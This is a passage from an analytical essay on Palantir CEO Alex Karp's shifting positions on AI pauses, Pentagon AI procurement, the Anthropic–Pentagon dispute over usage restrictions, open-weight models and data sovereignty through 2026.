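The original interview is hard to identify. The gentic.news page is dated 13 March 2026 but cites a post on X from 28 May 2025. The remark is not in the transcripts of Karp's TBPN interview of 12 March or his talk at an investors' summit the same month, The a16z Show's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp on the Zero-Sum AI Race* (2026). Sina Finance's Chinese post *Palantir CEO称暂停AI如同让对手获胜* (2026) repeated the remark on 13 September, again without naming an interview, and added that Karp thought calls for a pause amounted to letting the adversaries win.

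The source of a closely related statement is clearer. *Palantir CEO Says AI Will Take Power Away From Democratic Voters* (2026) quotes Karp as calling AI technologies "dangerous societally" and saying the "only justification" for them would be that adversaries will build them if America does not. These words appear to come from a CNBC interview of 12 March. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also quoted his prediction about voters from that interview.

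All this is in tension with the December statement, in which Karp wrote that the United States should seize its advantage in military AI "independent of the behavior of America's adversaries". That position belongs in the top row of the table, where racing is best whatever the rival does, while a willingness to pause if there were no rivals belongs in the middle row.

To reconcile the two, one could read Karp as saying that the Pentagon should not set its pace by what China is doing this year, because China will remain an adversary either way and armed forces also prepare for what a rival might do. On that reading, though, even a pause that China verifiably kept would not change his mind, which conflicts with his "only justification", since that would disappear if China stopped building. Karp made both kinds of statement in 2023 and neither has displaced the other, so this is an unresolved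 gap in his position rather than a change of mind.

### The labs ask for a slowdown

In September 2026, leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies with the most to lose from a pause, publicly supported slower development, so Karp could no longer say that only people without products wanted to slow down. According to Novak (2026), in *Palantir CEO Says AI Apocalypse Hype Is Mostly About Dodging Liability*, an Anthropic employee's resignation had brought warnings about human extinction into the mainstream news.

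At the start of the month he was still making his older case. He said in the conversation with Lutnick that IANS reported on 3 September that being left behind was "probably the biggest danger now". He accepted that the "doom message" had elements of truth, but complained that "a certain company" repeated it every day and had frightened people so much that they were resisting AI.

On CNBC on 17 September, Karp gave a new explanation for the labs' motives. According to Novak's report, he argued that the labs absorb sensitive data from their business customers and use it to improve their models, and that "every single one of my clients is going to sue". He said a company facing unlimited claims could escape only by offering the government perhaps half the business in return for protection. He thought the talk of regulation was a way to lead the public towards nationalisation without asking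 for it.

Parts of this deserve to be taken seriously. Customers worry about their data. When OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, mathematicians suspected that it had benefited from work they had uploaded to its coding tool. OpenAI denied using their work directly but could not rule out that the data had improved its model. Karp's question to any executive who says his product might kill people, "What are you doing about it?", is also fair.

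The claim about motives is much weaker. Karp offered no document or conversation to support it, and he protected it from contrary evidence by saying that people in business often don't say what they want. One part that could be tested was his doubt that there would ever be an S-1, the filing a company makes before it sells shares to the public. By November Anthropic had filed one and amended it, and a company hoping for nationalisation would not normally start by seeking private shareholders.

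In March, Karp said that an angry country would nationalise Silicon Valley if it took white-collar jobs and refused to help the military, Fortune (2026) reported. By September, he was instead claiming that the labs secretly wanted to be nationalised. Karp had something to gain from the later warning, because Palantir sells companies software for keeping control of their data while they use other firms' models.

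The labs say they cannot safely slow down one at a time. Each faces the same problem as a country in the table, with a competitor ready to take its customers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety together. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that safety work need not wait for an exemption. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' support for a slowdown was an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported.

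On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more definite proposal. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026), the labs would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and could raise a limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. They suggested using perplexity as the measure, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

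Anthropic answered on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but he thought perplexity was a bad basis for a limit. He argued that it misses much of what makes a model capable and that a lab could easily game it. Such a limit would also, in his view, push labs towards reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks and can make it more capable without making it better at predicting text.

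Kaplan's objection also matters for Karp's argument, because nobody can verify that labs are keeping to a limit if it can't be measured. But the proposal differs from the pause Karp has attacked for three years, since it would slow the labs only when their safeguards fell short and would apply to competitors together. If only American labs signed, his worry about China would remain, because a limit that delayed them by more than their lead would let the makers of Kimi catch up.

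## What became of the proposals on military AI

Karp's other main claim in December 2023 was that the Pentagon should buy much more AI, and buy it from commercial firms. By late 2026 the government had moved a long way in that direction. His statement was probably not the reason, since Shanahan and others had made many of the same proposals to the forum, and the biggest changes came from an administration that took office more than a year later.

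### How much money

The four senators who hosted the forums, known as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published their roadmap in May 2024. They wanted at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI innovation, a figure from an earlier national commission and nearly four times the $8.42 billion Karp had proposed for the Pentagon. They set no spending target for military AI, but supported defence funding "commensurate" with the threats and opportunities as part of any emergency spending bill.

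Their military priorities overlapped with Karp's. They wanted the Pentagon to connect its sensors and weapons, predict when equipment would need maintenance, and make data usable across programmes. But they also wanted it to build up its own supercomputing, AI capacity and expert staff, which is closer to what Allen and Biggs had recommended.

The Pentagon's AI request stayed at $1.8 billion for fiscal 2025, still about 0.2% of its budget. For fiscal 2026 it requested $13.4 billion under a new category, autonomy and autonomous systems. That was 1.4% of its total request of $961.6 billion, nominally above the 1% Karp had proposed. But most of the money was for hardware, including about $9.4 billion for uncrewed aircraft, and only about $1.2 billion was for software to make different kinds of machines work together. Karp wanted his 1% spent on commercial software, and by that measure the share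 may hardly have changed.

### A stronger preference for commercial products

Karp came closer to getting what he wanted on procurement. On 9 April 2025 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to give commercial products first preference. A week later he required any federal official who wanted a custom-made product to justify it in writing, with market research, and get a senior official's approval. He also ordered a rewrite of the Federal Acquisition Regulation to make it much shorter.

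The 1994 law required officials to check whether a commercial product would meet their needs. Under the executive order, they also had to persuade a superior that it wouldn't before they could reject it. The Pentagon can therefore still turn down a product it doesn't trust if the superior agrees, an option Karp's proposed mandate did not provide. But Karp had asked for an act of Congress, and a later president can revoke an executive order.

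Palantir became a software prime without needing the new rules. In March 2024 the Army chose it to lead work on TITAN, a truck-mounted station that gathers data from satellites, aircraft and ground sensors to help soldiers find targets. The $178 million contract covered ten prototypes, and established weapons makers such as Northrop Grumman worked under Palantir. In May 2024 the company won a five-year contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, which uses AI to pick out objects of military interest in images and other data. A year later the Pentagon raised that ceiling to almost $1.3 billion.

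The largest deal came in the summer of 2025, when the Army combined 75 contracts into one agreement with Palantir worth up to $10 billion over ten years. The Army has not promised to spend the full amount. It expected volume discounts and savings on reseller fees. Biggs had warned the senators about this kind of dependence on contractors.

TITAN and the first Maven contract both came a year before Trump's orders, when the Pentagon had more freedom to choose something else. They support Karp's view that a software company can do these jobs, but they also weaken his case for a mandate, since Palantir was winning contracts without one.

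### Testing and security approval

In February 2024 the Pentagon announced that it had a first working version of its plan to connect the armed services' sensors and weapons. The Global Information Dominance Experiments, which Karp had praised, helped to develop it.

The Pentagon's capacity for independent testing has shrunk. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office that oversees operational testing of new weapons and systems to 46 people, about half its previous size. Karp had not asked for this cut, but the exercises he proposed can't replace testers who can report that a product doesn't work. The senators had been clearer than Karp that AI systems should meet testing standards first, and they wanted a faster purchasing process for the ones that did.

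The government mostly tried to fix the security approval process itself. In March 2025 the FedRAMP programme began a redesign, called FedRAMP 20x, that replaces much of the paperwork with automated checks. The Pentagon started its own effort to approve software faster that spring. If these efforts work, start-ups will have less need to rely on an established company's existing approval, as Karp recommended. Palantir still found customers for that route, including the established AI company Anthropic, which joined FedStart in April 2025 to offer its model Claude to government agencies.

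### "All lawful purposes"

Human oversight was the one recommendation that Karp did not tie to a law or budget. In early 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon forced him to be more specific about it.

AI companies had signed contracts with the Pentagon that restricted how it could use their models. Gioino (2026) reported in *Palantir CEO’s rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company* that the Pentagon wanted to replace the restrictions with permission for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic's Dario Amodei said he could not agree "in good conscience". He insisted on ruling out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

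Amodei objected partly because the law had not caught up with AI. The government can legally buy a lot of data about Americans without a warrant, and he argued that AI could assemble those scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He also thought current models were too unreliable to choose and attack targets with no person involved. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but doesn't ban fully autonomous weapons, so a promise to use Claude only lawfully would not have excluded them.

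Hegseth labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", which threatened its business with other companies, and Anthropic sued. OpenAI made a deal for classified work. Meanwhile, the Pentagon confirmed that Claude had been important in preparing the American and Israeli strike on Iran.

Palantir was involved in the dispute because the Pentagon used Claude mainly through its software. Emil Michael, a senior defence official, alleged that Palantir had told the Pentagon that Anthropic was asking whether the military had used its models in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro (Mathews, 2026, *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was 'never a sense' AI products*). Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with Palantir. If the military stopped using Claude, Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its product around other models, so Karp had a commercial reason to want Anthropic to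 give way.

Karp said in an interview with Mathews that "there was never a sense that these products would be used domestically". By his account, the Pentagon's terms concerned only foreigners in a war. He may be right about the Pentagon's plans, but Anthropic was arguing about what the contract would permit, including under later officials with other plans. If the Pentagon had no interest in domestic surveillance, it would have given up little by agreeing to a ban, unless it objected on principle to a supplier setting limits. Karp's assurance also doesn't address autonomous weapons.

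Karp distinguished between uses of AI at home and abroad. He was "totally in favor" of limits on how domestic agencies use AI and thought Silicon Valley should form a consortium to impose them on itself, but he thought the military should have "wide license".

The first half of this fits the December statement's concern for privacy and civil liberties. The second half fits less well. Karp had written in 2023 that AI should empower humans "particularly" in national security and defence, because lives are at stake there. The two could be reconciled if officers and elected politicians did the overseeing and suppliers stayed out of it, which is a reasonable position because voters cannot remove the head of an AI company. But Karp also told Mathews that he would favour "very heavy" legal constraints if China, Russia and Iran were not going to build the same systems. So he objects to companies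 writing the rules and is also reluctant to have Congress write strict ones while adversaries are building, which leaves the Pentagon largely to oversee itself.

In the roadmap, the senators asked committees to consider whether to put parts of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons into law, or to require the Pentagon to notify Congress when it develops or deploys such weapons.

### Palantir's work at home

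Karp's support for domestic limits raises a question about Palantir's work for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which began under the Obama administration. Criticism of that work, including from Palantir employees, grew as ICE carried out aggressive operations in cities such as Minneapolis. In January 2026 Fortune reported on questions about a tool that used data from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, to find people to arrest.

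Karp replies that Palantir is "the anti-surveillance company". It has a privacy and civil liberties team of engineers, lawyers and philosophers, and an ethics hotline for staff. Palantir's *Privacy and Governance Whitepaper* (2024) describes the company's controls under headings that include use limitation, data minimisation, deletion and accountability.

Controls like these can stop an official from looking up an ex-wife, or leave a record if he does. They help much less when the agency's leaders have approved the use that critics object to, because the software then enforces the leaders' rules. The consortium Karp proposed could help in such cases if its members refused certain work, but he did not tell Mathews which work that would be. Companies could also stay out of the consortium, which is the weakness Schumer saw in the voluntary commitments of 2023.

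In April 2026 Palantir posted on X a 22-point summary of *The Technological Republic*, a book by Karp and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska. In *Palantir’s ‘Manifesto’ and the Digital Sovereignty of Other Nations*, Görgen (2026) quoted the post's claim that the technology elite has "an affirmative obligation to participate in the defense of the nation". In 2023 Karp had only urged reluctant executives to reconsider. Görgen also objected that the post dismissed ethical debates about military technology as "theatrical". Karp had told the senators that he wanted ethicists to take part in the Pentagon's experiments.

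Fortune (2026) reported that the most criticized point was that some cultures have proved "regressive and harmful". Because this claim came from a contractor that helps ICE, it made it harder to see Palantir's software as a neutral tool.

### Europe as a warning

Karp still says he wants AI regulated. On Fox Business on 27 July 2026, he said he was obviously "not in favor of" having no regulation. But he told the Trump administration not to copy Europe, which he said had regulated itself "out of business" (Moriarty, 2026, *Palantir CEO warns US against Europe's AI regulation path*). He wanted to know who would regulate AI, whether they would understand it, and whether the United States would "win" under their rules.

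The second of these questions follows from the December statement, in which he wanted people who know an industry to help write its rules. Yet the European Union's AI Act already does some of what he asked for. It sorts many uses of AI by risk, with stricter duties for uses such as hiring and policing, and it exempts systems used only for defence or national security. Karp's complaint, as Moriarty quotes it, was mostly that Europe was trying "to keep companies like Palantir out", and not about the cost of complying or the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, which a company could fairly complain about.

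He was also defending open-weight models. Chow (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models* that the three companies and others published a letter against such restrictions on 24 July. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had raised concerns that Chinese developers were building open-weight models with technology from American labs. The signatories argued that the United States should respond with strong open models of its own, since restrictions could drive innovation overseas. The dispute continued in December, when a software trade group was urging lawmakers to preserve access, as Dille (2026) reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*.

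This fits poorly with Karp's talk of an arms race, because China's armed forces can download an American open-weight model too. The best reply is that China already leads in open models, so withholding American ones would deny it little. That reply weakens as the models become more dangerous. Amodei, whose company did not sign the letter, said Anthropic had never advocated a ban, but he disputed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic’s Amodei defends open-weight stance following critique from Palantir’s Karp*).

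Open-weight models would also protect Palantir from another dispute like Anthropic's. A developer can attach conditions to a model it gives away, but it cannot switch the model off or see what the military does with it on a classified network. Karp, however, said he liked these models because customers wanted them and they sometimes worked better than the leading closed models.

### Sovereignty, and from whom

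In July 2026 Palantir published a paper, "Institutional Sovereignty in the Age of AI", with 15 steps companies and governments could take to protect themselves from AI labs. In *Alex Karp is saying what every angry CEO is thinking about AI*, Higgins (2026) explained the worry behind it, that labs learn from their customers' data and decisions and could take over the value of their businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic have policies against training on business customers' data. In a related post on X, Palantir told institutions to keep their data and own their model weights, advice that The Next Web's *Palantir’s ‘AI sovereignty’ manifesto is a war on how AI makes money* compared to a sales pitch. Karp acknowledged his interest, and in November he told investors that the "Sovereign AI moment" was "purpose-built for Palantir", 24/7 Wall St.'s *Palantir CEO Karp bets on Sovereign AI* (2026) reported.

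The advice is still sensible, because an agency that runs its own copy of a model doesn't lose it when a supplier raises the price or objects to a war. But in 2023 Karp wanted Congress to stop the Pentagon from developing its own AI software whenever a commercial product was available. These positions are consistent only if the customer should own the model but rent the surrounding software, which Palantir sells.

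European governments have applied the same reasoning to Palantir. France's domestic intelligence agency dropped the company for a French supplier, ChapsVision, over concerns about control of its data. Karp said such French restrictions were "backfiring", according to *Palantir chief says France's digital sovereignty push 'backfiring'* (Kitson, 2026). *Palantir's clash with Europe exposes the limits of technological sovereignty* (Oren, 2026) reported that by December he was accusing European officials of recklessness for turning away from American technology. He could be right that ChapsVision's product is worse. That would make independence expensive, but a government may decide to pay for it, much as Palantir advises its own customers to pay for independence from the labs.

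In 2023, England's National Health Service awarded a Palantir-led group a contract worth up to £330 million. Palantir may not sell the service's data or train AI on it. An article in International Policy Digest proposed testing instead whether the service could leave the platform without severe disruption. The US Army could apply the same test to the software it buys under its ten-year agreement, and it would learn more by trying to move one system to another supplier than by reading the contract.
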